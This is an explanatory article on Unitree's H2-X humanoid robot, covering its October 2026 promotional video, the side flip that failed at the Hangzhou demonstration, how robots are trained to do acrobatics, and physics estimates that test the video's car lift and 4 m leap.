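# Unitree's H2-X humanoid robot: the promotional video and the fall at its live demonstration, October 2026

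## Unitree and how its robots came to do acrobatics

Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou in eastern China, presented its H2-X humanoid robot on 21 October 2026 with a video of kung fu moves and staged rescues. The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X attempted a side flip, a sideways somersault in the air from standing, but missed the landing and lost part of a leg, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo, drawing mixed reactions* (2026). By then Unitree had been publishing videos of robot acrobatics for more than two years, and researchers had described in detail how to train a robot to do such movements.

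### The company and the H2

Unitree was founded in 2016 and makes four-legged robots and humanoids. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026), it develops the main parts itself: motors, reducers (gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force), controllers and laser distance sensors. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, or 32.4% of the world market, and has shipped more than 33,000 four-legged robots since its founding, according to the prospectus for its share sale. The company lists research and education, industrial inspection, security patrol and emergency rescue as the main uses for its robots.

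On 19 August 2026 Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list on China's domestic stock market, on the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. From then on, the audience for its videos included public shareholders. The share sale raised 6.099 billion yuan (roughly US$900 million), more than three times the company's 2025 revenue. Global Times, in *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026), put revenue at 1.699 billion yuan for 2025 and 1.15 billion for the first half of 2026.

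Unitree launched the H2, its standard full-size humanoid, in October 2025. Its frame is made of aluminium, titanium alloy and high-strength plastics, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). Unitree's product page lists a height of 182 cm and a weight of about 70 kg with the battery. The robot has 31 independently moving joints (degrees of freedom), with six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and two in the neck. The maximum torque, or turning force, is 360 newton-metres (N·m) in the strongest leg joints and 120 N·m in the arm joints. A torque of 360 N·m would hold up about 37 kg at the end of a horizontal bar one metre long. The maximum values may vary with the situation and configuration, according to a footnote. A charge lasts about three hours. Unitree's online shop lists the H2 at US$29,900.

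The same product page asks users to keep a safe distance from the machine and strongly advises individuals to understand the limitations of humanoid robots before buying one.

All these numbers describe the H2. Unitree had not published full specifications for the H2-X when it released the video. That same day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) cautioned in *宇树发布H2-X“功夫传奇”机器人，这次主打“守护”* (2026) that the new robot's configuration might differ.

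### How engineers teach a robot to flip

Engineers usually teach a robot to somersault through motion tracking, in which they train a controller, mostly in simulation, to reproduce a recorded human movement without losing balance, rather than programming each joint. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Berkeley and Stanford, explains the method clearly and applies it to Unitree's G1, a humanoid 1.3 m tall that weighs 35 kg. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the G1. Its ten authors include Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, so it is probably a good guide to the company's own practice.

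**Recording the movement.** Someone performs the kick or flip, either in a motion-capture studio or in front of an ordinary camera. Studios give clean data but cost a lot. *KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took the cheaper route, collecting 197 training videos of national-level martial artists and cutting them into 1,726 clips. Software then estimates the performer's pose in every frame. In jumps, the reconstructed body tends to hover on the way down, and the feet sink into the floor on landing. Earlier projects often threw such clips away. *KungfuAthleteBot* repaired them by making the body fall as gravity requires, so that its height a time *t* after the peak is the peak height minus ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

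**Fitting it to the robot.** A robot's proportions and joints differ from a person's, so another program converts each human pose into joint angles the robot can adopt. This produces a reference motion, a frame-by-frame list of body positions with no information about force. Lei and colleagues point out that in a backflip, a human knee and a robot knee may trace the same path with very different torques, and that the recording cannot supply the robot's. The robot has to learn those torques in training.

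**Training in simulation.** The controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the network receives the current frame of the reference motion, the robot's joint angles and speeds, its tilt and rotation, and the network's own previous command, then outputs a target angle for every joint. A physics simulator calculates how the body would move, and the program scores the result. Liao and colleagues measure errors in position, orientation, speed and rate of rotation across selected parts of the body. They convert each error into a reward of exp(−*e*/σ²), where *e* is the mean squared error and σ sets how much error is tolerable. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. The program adds the four rewards and subtracts penalties for straining joints against their limits, jerky commands and collisions between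 limbs.

An attempt ends as soon as the torso strays too far from the reference in height or tilt. The next attempt starts from another point in the movement, more often one where earlier attempts failed. When Liao and colleagues spread the starting points evenly, the controller still failed at the cartwheel in a long dance sequence after 30,000 rounds of training. When they started more attempts from the hard passages, it completed the whole sequence after 8,000 rounds.

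How strict the training is at the start also matters. Lei and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel to train a controller on a 360° side flip. When they demanded close tracking from the beginning, attempts ended too early for the controller to learn anything useful, and the average reward stuck at 7.8. When they began with loose tolerances and tightened them later, the average reward reached 54.6.

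**Varying the physics.** A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so a controller tuned to one simulated body may fail on the real one. Researchers therefore change the simulated world from one attempt to the next. Liao and colleagues vary the friction of the floor, small calibration errors in the joints and the position of the torso's centre of mass, and they also disturb the robot at random. Wang and colleagues add uneven ground, widen many of the ranges by up to half, and model the motors more realistically by reducing the available torque to zero as the joint turns faster. They also penalise violent braking at the knees, because hard landings can trip the real robot's protection against excess current.

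They then tested these additions step by step on the physical G1. Flips became stable once the training included the motor limits, but acrobatic moves with hard landings became stable only with the braking penalty.

**Correcting balance on the robot.** The finished controller runs on the robot's own computer and sets new joint targets 50 times a second. A simpler, lower-level loop turns those targets into torques. On the G1 used in *Extreme-RGMT* (Ma, Yu et al., 2026), this loop runs 500 times a second and makes each joint behave like a damped spring, pulling harder the further the joint is from its target. Liao and colleagues keep the springs fairly soft because stiff joints, though they would follow the reference motion more exactly in free space, amplify sensor noise and yield less when a foot hits the ground.

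Once the robot's feet leave the floor, its path and total spin are fixed, and the controller can only rearrange its limbs. A mistake at take-off is therefore still largely uncorrected at landing. Ma and colleagues found that the difficulty of such movements is concentrated in a few short stretches, above all the adjustment of posture in flight and the recovery on touchdown. A reference motion doesn't help after a failure, because the recording ends when the performer finishes. Lei and colleagues had to add falls to the training before their G1 could get up and resume its movement, with an average recovery time of about 0.7 seconds.

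The results on real hardware are good. Wang and colleagues report 157 attempts by a G1 at 24 different movements, all with a single controller:

| Type of movement | Movements | Attempts | Completed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 53 | 96% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
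| All | 24 | 157 | 143 | 91% |

An attempt counted as a success if nobody had to step in and no safety shutdown ended it, so it could still count if the robot stumbled and recovered. The G1 weighs half as much as an H2. Unitree's product page for the H2 lists no such success rates.

### Routine, teleoperation and autonomy

Robots that flip or kick on film may be controlled in quite different ways, which viewers often cannot tell apart from the footage alone.

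The simplest case is a trained routine. Liao and colleagues had a G1 perform a side kick five times in a row, with an operator switching on the controller each time. The robot kept its own balance throughout, but the movement was set in advance. The controller receives no camera images, so the robot would kick the same way whether or not anything was in front of it.

In teleoperation, a person directs the robot's movements live from a distance. Ma and colleagues put an operator in a suit of motion sensors and had a G1 copy flips and kicks, including a running side flip, as the operator performed them. The robot completed 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 18 of 20 when it followed recordings of similarly difficult movements. The small gap is rather impressive because sensor suits give noisier data than cleaned-up recordings. With live walking, crawling, jumping and calisthenics, the robot completed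 all 20 attempts. Teleoperation is also used to collect training data, and Unitree offers software for this with the H2 Plus, a version of the H2 for developers.

An autonomous robot must also perceive the situation and choose its action itself, without a script or an operator. The G1 did this only partly in the navigation tests by Liao and colleagues. Given a destination, it automatically worked out its steps and steered around obstacles, but a motion-capture system supplied the information about its surroundings and a separate computer did the planning. A bodyguard robot would have to recognise an attack with its own sensors and then pick a response. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal noted in *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) that it remains unclear whether the robot in the H2-X video acted autonomously, under teleoperation or from a program.

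### The films before the H2-X

Unitree's run of acrobatic videos began in March 2024, when its H1 humanoid did a standing backflip. The H1 is about 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg, according to Unitree. Atlas, a robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, had done backflips for years, but with hydraulics, which are heavy and can leak. The technology magazine New Atlas reported that the H1 was the first humanoid to do a standing backflip without hydraulics. Its electric motors had a peak torque of 360 N·m, the same figure that Unitree later gave for the H2's legs. Unitree had trained the movement by reinforcement learning in simulation. The robot needed a small extra jump to steady itself after landing. New Atlas admired the feat but saw little use for it beyond entertaining party guests.

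A year later, the much smaller G1 performed a side flip. In the video the robot crouches, springs up, turns sideways in the air and lands mainly on its left leg, then steadies itself almost at once when the other foot comes down. Company representatives told Live Science that this movement also relied on reinforcement learning, and that the main change since the backflip was a faster, more responsive algorithm (*Watch this humanoid robot perform a side flip for the first time*).

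Unitree published the film with an unusual assurance, quoted in Wevolver's *World's First Side-Flipping Humanoid Robot* (2025): "Zero malfunctions/damage occurred during programming and filming." If that is accurate, a G1 could practise and perform side flips without breaking, which counts in the hardware's favour. But the statement does not give the number of attempts or clearly rule out falls, since a light robot can fall without damage and the company may not have counted a missed landing as a malfunction.

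A film of 4 January 2026 showed the H2 doing acrobatics. *China's Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks* (Ngo, 2026) describes backflips, flying kicks, blows to sandbags of 30 and 60 kg, and a spinning kick that shatters a hanging watermelon before the robot lands cleanly. In one shot the H2 takes a running start towards Wang Xingxing, who looks startled and steps back. Unitree's acrobatics now included a robot with the height and weight of an adult, and the film was as much about striking things as about balance.

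Two days before the stock market listing, Unitree released a video of a robot nicknamed "Superman". It jumped two metres from a standstill, about 30 cm above the human record, and ran at 12.66 metres per second, faster than any person. According to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026), the company had spent just over three months on the robot and said it still had a lot to improve.

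By October 2026, people who followed these films had watched Unitree's robots go from a slightly untidy backflip to jumps and sprints beyond human limits in under two and a half years. They had good reason to take a flip by a full-size robot for granted and to expect something harder in the next film. They also had reason to see the robots as more useful than before. New Atlas had seen a party trick in 2024, but some of the people who commented on the H2-X video hoped that a single humanoid would one day be enough to guard a house, as Global Times reported in *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian,' sparking discussion on humanoid robots* (2026). The side flip that went wrong in Hangzhou was an older trick, which Unitree had first shown nineteen months earlier on a robot 1.3 m tall.

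## The H2-X video of 21 October 2026

Unitree released the H2-X video on YouTube, X and the Chinese messaging service WeChat on the afternoon of 21 October. It runs for 61 seconds, according to Wiedza o Chinach's *Unitree H2-X* (2026), a report on a Polish news site about China. The robot shows its strength and agility in the first part, then plays bodyguard and rescuer alongside actors and dummies in the second.

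The tone differed from that of the film Unitree had used to introduce the H2 a year earlier. That film showed pirouettes, karate moves and a walk down an improvised catwalk, as Live Science described in *Watch new humanoid robot pirouette, pose and pull off deft karate moves*. The new video shows at least ten separate actions, with about six seconds for each, which may be one reason press reports disagree on so many details.

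### Jumps, kicks and dented cars

The South Korean reporter 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 유니트리 H2-X 공개…'경호·차량 들어올리기' 시연, 최대 8시간 작동*, gives the most detailed sequence of the athletic scenes. The robot jumps over a passenger car, dents a car door with a kick and elbows a bonnet. Then, in a scrapyard at night, it jumps down from a red container, regains its balance, turns, and throws punches and kicks. Wiedza o Chinach lists the blows to the car first, including knee strikes, followed by somersaults and flying kicks.

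The damage to the cars was visible but limited. *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), describes obvious dents in a door and a bonnet. Four days after the film came out, Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) said the robot could "kick in a car door", which sounds more like breaking the door open than denting it.

It is less clear how the robot got over the car. *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) describes front flips over cars. But the Xinhua report *秀我中国｜会功夫的机器人来了 续航8小时* (刘 and 朱, 2026) uses the Chinese gymnastics term for a forward roll (前滚翻), not the one for a somersault in the air (空翻). The robot may have rolled across the car or dived over it, and the descriptions don't establish whether it touched the bodywork.

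The same two words help to settle the most striking disagreement, which is over the leap from a platform about 4 m high. 刘 and 朱 describe a jump down followed by a forward roll. Wiedza o Chinach and 观察者网 both report that the robot rolled to cushion its landing and then stood up. RoboHub, an X account about robots, also reports that the robot rolled and got up, in a post that the Texas newspaper The Gilmer Mirror reprinted in *Unitree unveils H2-X robot* (2026). Only RoboHub mentions that the robot landed on mats.

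Some outlets described the roll as a somersault. Within a day of the release, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報) reported in *宇樹科技發表H2-X人型機械人* (2026) that the robot leapt from the platform and completed a 空翻 (somersault). Global Times later wrote that the robot could "perform a flip after jumping". Free Press Journal mentions backflips, but among the robot's general abilities, not as a move off the platform.

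The robot very probably did a forward roll rather than a somersault in the air. In all four accounts that mention a roll, the robot jumps down and then rolls, and in three of them it gets up again. The accounts that describe a somersault leave out how it landed. The mistake is easy to make in English because "somersaulting", Landymore's word for this scene, can mean either a roll along the ground or a turn in the air. The difference matters because a roll spreads the impact over more of the body and more time, whereas the side flip in Hangzhou the next day had to end on the robot's feet.

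### The staged rescues

The protection scenes involve a knife attacker, an intruder with a stick, a child in front of a moving car and a person trapped under another car. Unitree staged all of them, and two used dummies in place of the people in danger.

In the knife scene, the robot protects a woman from an armed man. 观察者网 and 김 describe it as blocking the attacker, Wiedza o Chinach as standing up to him, and Landymore as scaring him off. Only Free Press Journal says it disarms him. The same newspaper reports that the robot fights off the intruder with the stick, whereas RoboHub saw only a face-off. *中国最新款机器人，把外国人看呆了！但关注点却歪了* (2026), in Global Times' Chinese-language sister paper 环球时报, makes the strongest claim, that the robot can beat up robbers. Most of these descriptions fit a robot that puts itself in the way, which is a rather different product from one that takes a knife from someone.

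**The moving car.** The robot moved a child-sized dummy out of the path of a slow-moving car. Several reports call the dummy a pedestrian. According to 环球时报, the robot knocked it down, and Landymore saw it go flying onto the pavement, an impact he thought would cause brain damage in a real child. Free Press Journal describes the robot "pulling" the pedestrian away, a gentler rescue, but nearly every other report describes a push or a tackle. The scene shows a heavy machine reaching the right place in time, but it is a poor demonstration of how to save a child because the rescue itself might have caused a serious injury.

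In one scene, the robot raises the front end of a car while someone pulls a dummy out from underneath. The car's rear wheels presumably stayed on the ground, so the robot did not carry its full weight. Unitree captioned the scene "道具实拍，仅供参考" (roughly "real footage with props, for reference only"), 环球时报 reported. The caption doesn't identify the props. The dummy may have been the only one, or the car may have been one too, and it would be far easier to lift with its engine removed. Unitree has not disclosed whether the robot had help with the lift.

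News reports left out more details of this scene than of any other. Less than an hour after the first Chinese news items about the robot, *宇树发布功夫传奇人形机器人* (2026), from the financial news site 财经网, reported that it could lift a car with its bare hands, without mentioning the front end or the props. The next morning, the technology site Kuai Keji ran a headline about the robot lifting a car to save people, and the same phrase was trending on Weibo. Even 环球时报, which printed Unitree's caption, wrote that the robot had lifted a car that would normally weigh several tonnes. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026) was more careful about the front end but still said the robot used its bare hands.

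Accurate and exaggerated versions both appeared from the first day, and 观察者网 still described the front end and the forward roll correctly on 24 October, so the exaggerations did not simply build up over time. They were more common in short news items, probably because an editor with one sentence to fill cuts qualifications such as "the front end of" first.

### What Unitree claimed in words

Unitree called the robot "Kung Fu Legend: Guardian" and presented it on X as a machine to "serve and guard" its owner, according to Free Press Journal. This added guarding to the company's earlier description of the H2, which the captions to its 2025 video called "born to serve everyone safely and friendly", as Live Science reported.

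Global Times reported that Unitree intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue. Unitree had already listed both among the main uses for its robots before its share sale. Free Press Journal, citing a Ukrainian technology site, adds firefighting, though none of the descriptions of the video mentions a fire.

Unitree also said the footage was real and not sped up, according to both Wiedza o Chinach and RoboHub's post. This assurance is useful because faster playback would make the kicks look quicker and harder than they were, but it does not cover the number of takes.

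#### Eight hours of standing

The most widely repeated number was an endurance of about eight hours, compared with three for the H2. The eight-hour figure is for standing, as stated in 中财网's *宇树科技发布人形机器人“H2-X”，站立续航约8小时* (2026), which is based on Unitree's WeChat post, and in an on-screen caption reported by Free Press Journal.

Unitree itself seems to have made the qualification easy to miss. Free Press Journal reports that the company's post on X gave a maximum endurance of about eight hours, and it attributes the standing condition only to the caption. Yicai reported the maximum without the condition at 15:30 on launch day, two hours before 中财网 published the fuller version. The headline of TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* cited an "8-hour battery life". Global Times called the figure a "maximum operating time", and 环球时报 described it as eight hours of guarding a home.

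The comparison with the H2 is therefore doubtful. The distributor RobotShop's *Unitree H2 Overview* gives that robot about three hours of "runtime" but does not indicate that it was standing still. Walking, lifting and kicking take more energy than standing, which uses the motors mainly to hold the robot's posture. Some of the apparent gain may come from the easier condition and some from a larger battery or more efficient parts. 凤凰网 pointed out on the day of the launch that Unitree had not disclosed the test conditions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

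Eight hours of standing would still be useful for a robot guarding a door, since it would cover a normal night shift. But it is a poor guide to how long the robot could patrol a building, and a worse one to how long it could perform the feats in the video. Endurance on one charge may also matter less than the headlines implied, because owners can quickly swap the H2's battery and might be able to do the same with the H2-X's.

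#### Two to three metres away

Unitree asked people to use the H2-X safely and in a friendly way. A notice in the video also advised them to stay at least two to three metres from the robot, according to 观察者网.

The distance is sensible because a robot as tall as the H2, at about 1.8 m, could hit someone nearly two metres away just by toppling over, and a kick or a step could extend its reach. The much lighter G1 has already hurt people at close range. Landymore recalls videos of one kicking a small child in the chest and another hitting someone on the nose.

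But the protection scenes only work if people ignore the advice. The woman has to be close to the robot for it to shield her from the knife. The child dummy takes the full force of the robot's body. A helper reaches under the lifted car for the dummy while the robot holds up the front end, which puts the helper close to the robot, since a typical car is less than two metres wide. If the robot slipped or lost power, both it and the car could injure the helper.

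Wiedza o Chinach reads the rescue scenes as the direction in which Unitree wants to develop its humanoids. On that reading, the film is consistent with the notice, which applies to the robot as it is now. This seems fair to the company, which did label its props. It also means that, on Unitree's own advice, nobody should yet use the H2-X for the job in the video's title. A robot that must stay three metres from the person it guards could perhaps watch a gate or raise an alarm, but it could not do what the H2-X does in the second half of the video.

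### What Unitree did not publish

Unitree gave no price, sales date or full specifications with the video. TechRadar thought the robot was unlikely to go on general sale. 김 noted that the company had not explained how it produced the feats or whether the robot acted by itself.

Some reports filled in missing specifications with figures for the standard H2. The Russian business site RB.RU, in *В Китае показали робота-телохранителя H2-X* (2026), listed the new robot's height as 182 cm, which is the H2's height, and reported that it had reinforced joints and a "protection function". Unitree had not confirmed any change to the joints, according to Free Press Journal, though stronger joints would be plausible for a robot that jumps off platforms and kicks cars.

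## What the filmed feats require, and what a film cannot prove

Without specifications for the H2-X, the best available check on the film is to calculate what its feats would require. The car lift and the leap from the platform need only school physics and the H2's weight and joint torques. The results are estimates, because the car's dimensions are assumptions and the H2-X may have different motors and joints.

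### Lifting the front of a car: an estimate

A car raised at the front turns about its rear axle, much as a wheelbarrow turns about its wheel. The lifting force has to balance the turning effect, or moment, of the car's weight about that axle. Suppose the car has a mass of 1,500 kg, its centre of mass lies 1.5 m ahead of the rear axle, and the robot's hands hold the bumper 3.5 m ahead of it. Then

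*F* × 3.5 m = 1,500 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1.5 m

and the force *F* comes to about 6,300 newtons, or 6.3 kN. At that point the front wheels just leave the ground. The force equals the weight of about 640 kg, roughly nine times the weight of the robot. 环球时报 describes a clip, posted by someone commenting on the Unitree video, in which passers-by at a road accident needed many helpers to lift a car off a victim. Eight people sharing 6.3 kN would each have to lift about 80 kg.

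The robot's feet carry the car's load plus its own weight of 0.7 kN, so each leg bears about 3.5 kN. This is much less demanding than it sounds, because the knee motor only has to keep the knee from folding, not lift the load directly. The torque needed is the force multiplied by the distance from the knee to the line of force, which runs from the foot to the hip. With 360 N·m available, that distance can be at most 360 ÷ 3,500, or about 10 cm.

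Unitree gives the H2's thigh and lower leg a combined length of 1,045 mm. If the two are equally long, a 10 cm offset corresponds to a knee bent by about 23° from straight. A nearly straight leg carries the load through its frame, so the motor needs to supply little torque. With the knee bent at a right angle, holding the same load would require about 1,300 N·m, more than three times the peak torque.

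Balance is just as strict a requirement. The car pulls down on the robot's hands with nine times the robot's weight, so for every centimetre the hands are in front of the point where the feet support the load, the robot's centre of mass must be about nine centimetres behind it. The robot can't shift its centre of mass back very far, so its hands must be almost above its feet, with its toes under the bumper.

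Raising a car's body on its springs takes much less force than lifting its wheels off the ground. The body starts to rise as soon as someone takes part of its weight off the springs. In an ordinary car, the axles might be 2.7 m apart and the two front springs might have a combined stiffness of 50 kN per metre. With those values, 2.1 kN, a third of the force needed to lift the front wheels, would raise the bumper by about 7 cm. Each of the robot's legs would bear 1.4 kN, and its knees could bend almost 60° before the torque on them exceeded 360 N·m. That lift might free someone pinned under the bodywork, but not under a wheel.

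The springs also help with a full lift, because the force needed is small at first, when the knees are most bent, and reaches 6.3 kN only when the legs can be almost straight. Even so, lifting the wheels of a 1,500 kg car off the ground would take an H2 close to its limits.

The arms look weaker than the legs. In the car lift, each arm would carry about 3.2 kN. With 120 N·m of torque at the elbow, the joint could be no more than about 4 cm from the line of force, so the arms would have to hang almost straight. Unitree lists an arm payload of about 7 kg, or 15 kg at peak. This most likely refers to a load held away from the body, since 120 N·m would hold about 18 kg at the end of an outstretched 69 cm arm. The load on each arm in the car lift would be some twenty times the peak payload, but the pull a straight arm can withstand depends on the strength of the bearings, wrist and grip, for which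 Unitree publishes no figures.

The hips have to keep the torso from folding forward. Two hip joints of 360 N·m each could do this only if the hands were within about 11 cm of the hips horizontally. The whole load also passes through the waist, for which Unitree gives no torque. If the waist were as strong as a leg joint, the hands would have to be within 6 cm of it horizontally. These limits are hard to meet because an upright robot of the H2's size has its hands roughly 70 to 80 cm above the ground, higher than the lower edge of most bumpers. To reach down, it must bend its knees or lean forward, and both require more torque.

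A brief lift is still plausible if the robot gets a good grip close to its body and straightens up as the load grows. It would probably have to be brief because the H2 Plus page lists both torques as peak values, and electric motors can usually hold their peak for only a short time before they overheat. The Chinese technology outlet Bianews (2026), in *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿，前一天刚演示踢凹车门*, also describes the lift as a short burst of force. But a rescuer may have to hold the car up until someone has pulled the victim clear.

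The props could make the feat considerably easier. Removing 250 kg of engine and gearbox from above the front axle would reduce the force from 6.3 to about 4.4 kN, and the knees could then be up to 14 cm from the line of force. The scene could therefore show either a remarkable feat or a fairly comfortable one.

Pulling a car takes much less force than lifting its front end. A Unitree G1 pulled a 1.4-tonne car, according to VnExpress' *China's 35-kg humanoid robot pulls 1.4-ton car*. One commenter quoted there objected that the 1,400 kg meant nothing, because the force depends on the friction of the rolling wheels. That is largely right. On a hard, level floor, rolling resistance is typically 1 to 1.5% of a car's weight, so the G1 probably needed only 140 to 210 N once the car was moving. The estimated force for the front-end lift is at least thirty times as large.

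### Jumping down four metres: an estimate

In the leap from the platform, the robot falls about 4 m and hits the ground at √(2*gh*), or 8.9 m/s (about 32 km/h). A 70 kg robot gains 2.7 kilojoules (kJ) of kinetic energy in that fall, which has to be absorbed on landing.

How hard the landing is depends mainly on the distance over which the body comes to rest. If the robot falls a height *h* and then stops over a distance *d*, gravity acts on it the whole way down, and the ground has to do all the stopping in the last part. Setting the two amounts of work equal gives an average force of

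*F* = *mg*(1 + *h*/*d*)

where *mg* is the robot's weight, about 690 N. With *h* at 4 m and *d* at 0.5 m, the average is 6.2 kN, nine times the robot's weight. The peak would be higher. If the resistance increased evenly with depth, as in a spring, the peak would be twice the average.

Half a metre is a deep knee bend for a robot of this size, folding its knees by about 117°. If both knees braked at the full 360 N·m throughout, they would absorb about 1.5 kJ, half of the 3.1 kJ to be absorbed once the last half metre of descent is included. The hips and ankles could absorb more, but even if they were as strong as the knees, all six joints together would barely be enough. An H2 that dropped 4 m onto a hard floor and tried to stop on its feet alone would therefore probably collapse or break something.

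The forward roll in the film lets the body keep sinking after the feet touch, until the robot's back is on the ground. It also turns part of the fall into forward motion and rotation. The table shows how much the roll and mats help, assuming a roll stretches the vertical stopping distance to 0.8 m and thick mats add another 0.3 m.

| Landing | Stopping distance | Average force |
|---|---|---|
| On nearly stiff legs | 0.1 m | 28 kN |
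| Deep knee bend | 0.5 m | 6.2 kN |
| Forward roll | 0.8 m | 4.1 kN |
| Forward roll on thick mats | 1.1 m | 3.2 kN |

The roll and the mats together would halve the average force compared with a landing on the feet, and would lengthen the time available from about 0.11 to 0.25 seconds. RoboHub, in the post reprinted by The Gilmer Mirror, called the whole sequence "a serious test of joint strength and whole-body control". The estimate supports the claim about control more than the one about joint strength, since the robot's technique spares its joints much of the load. The robot still has to begin the roll at the right moment and in the right posture, and getting up afterwards shows that nothing essential broke.

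The leap and the car lift involve similar forces but test different things. The robot can choose its posture before it lifts the car, but when it lands, the force arrives within a fraction of a second, at whatever angle its limbs are at. *宇树H2-X人形机器人侧空翻表演时腿部脱落，官方暂未回应* (TechWeb, 2026) cites unnamed industry analysts who make the same distinction, saying that a joint that delivers 360 N·m does not necessarily absorb an impact equally well.

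### Who chose the movements

The car lift and the leap are physically possible, but that does not show whether the robot recognised the situations it was in, and neither does the film. Because the footage alone cannot show whether a script, an operator or the robot itself chose the movements, 김 concluded that the robot's athletic performance and its ability to work autonomously need separate assessments. In his view, the acrobatic scenes were mainly meant to show control of posture in the air, stable landings and whole-body coordination. These skills do not require a robot to recognise objects such as a knife.

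On the afternoon of the launch, 凤凰网's technology desk warned that the scenes did not establish that the robot could carry out such rescues autonomously in a real environment. Sing Tao cited unnamed industry experts who said that the car rescue and the bodyguard scenes were specifically programmed. They are probably right, since everyone in a staged scene knows where to stand and when to move, and a set routine is the simplest way to film it. But the article does not explain how the experts knew, and Unitree has not confirmed it. The footage would look much the same if an operator had been directing the robot live.

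A hidden operator used to be easier to catch in person. In the late 1970s, the American company Quasar Industries exhibited a household robot called Klatu that appeared to chat with people. *2027——人形机器人“电影宣发”大撞车之年* (斯马克开源, 2026) recounts how four people from Carnegie Mellon University's artificial intelligence laboratory went to see it in a Pittsburgh department store. They noticed that a man in a blue suit, about ten feet from the robot, murmured into his hand whenever it spoke. Viewers of a film can't look around the room like that, because they see only what the camera shows.

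A company can remove much of the doubt by adding a caption that says how the robot is controlled. 斯马克开源 notes that 1X, the maker of the household robot NEO, marked only two tasks in its official demonstration video as autonomous, opening a door and putting dishes in place. This suggests that the other scenes were not autonomous. Unitree captioned its props and the conditions for its battery figure, so it could also have labeled the type of control.

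Strength is only one part of what a rescue would take. Working from the scenes in the video, a robot acting by itself would also need to:

- notice that something is wrong, and tell an attacker with a knife from someone cutting up a parcel;
- decide whether to step in at all, which Landymore doubted it could do without being told;
- find a part of the car that will bear the load, since a plastic bumper cover may simply tear off;
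- check that the car cannot roll away, and that lifting it will not shift the weight onto the victim;
- feel through its hands and feet when something starts to slip, and adjust before it falls;
- hold the load steady until the person is out, then lower it without trapping the helper;
- limit its own force when it touches people, and fail safely if a motor or the battery gives out.

The experts cited by Sing Tao said three of these areas need much more work: computer vision, force feedback and safety limits. Stronger motors don't make any of them easier, and they probably make the last one harder, as the tackle on the child dummy suggests.

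### How many takes

Unitree says it did not speed up the footage, which addresses one kind of deception. Another robot maker, UBTech, recently faced a more serious charge. Brett Adcock, the founder of its competitor Figure, studied the reflections in a film of UBTech's robots standing in formation and said most of the robots were computer-generated. UBTech responded with a continuous shot, at original speed and with the original sound, in which a drone weaves between the robots, 斯马克开源 reports. Such footage is good evidence that the machines exist, but it cannot show how often they succeed, because a company may film the same shot many times and release the best take.

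The effect of choosing is easy to calculate. If a movement succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* takes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that every take fails. For a movement that works 30% of the time, the chance that ten takes all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the film crew has about a 97% chance of getting at least one good take. The same movement has a 70% chance of failing when performed once before an audience.

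| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 takes | At least one success in 30 takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real takes are not quite independent, because engineers adjust the controller after a failure, which raises the odds for the next attempt, while worn or overheated joints lower them. Even so, after ten takes, a movement that works 30% of the time is almost as likely to end up in a finished film as one that works 90% of the time, so viewers learn very little about how reliable the movement is. They would learn more from one announced live attempt, because the 90% movement is three times as likely to succeed.

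Editing can also make separate successful takes look like one unbroken run. The H2-X film contains at least ten actions, which need not come from the same run. If each worked 90% of the time, a robot attempting ten in a row would complete them all only 35% of the time.

In 2019, OpenAI presented a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, and film of it doing so was impressive. According to 斯马克开源, the hand succeeded about 60% of the time overall, but about 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which took 26 rotations. Film of one successful attempt could look the same whether the hand always solved the cube or failed four times out of five. OpenAI disclosed the success rates, so the public knows how often the hand failed.

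The number of takes and failures behind the H2-X video is unknown. The much lighter G1 flipped reliably in tests by Wang and colleagues, so Unitree may well have filmed some of these scenes at the first or second attempt. The leap from 4 m and the car lift are less familiar and involve higher loads, and there are no comparable published trials from which to guess their success rates.

### What a machine can do at its best

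Showing the best take is a legitimate way to present a machine, just as a sporting record counts even if the athlete never repeats it. One genuine success proves that the motors are strong enough, that the frame can survive the load at least once, and that a controller for the movement exists. Those are real achievements, even if other takes failed. A robot also tends to manage a feat before it can repeat it dependably. Unitree's H1 did an untidy backflip, and the company's G1 later did backflips reliably.

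Many of Unitree's customers may be satisfied with peak ability. 斯马克开源, citing the share prospectus, reports that research and education brought in more than 70% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and industrial and commercial uses less than 10%. A university laboratory that buys a robot to develop better controllers mainly needs to know what the hardware can do. It expects failures, including many from its own experiments.

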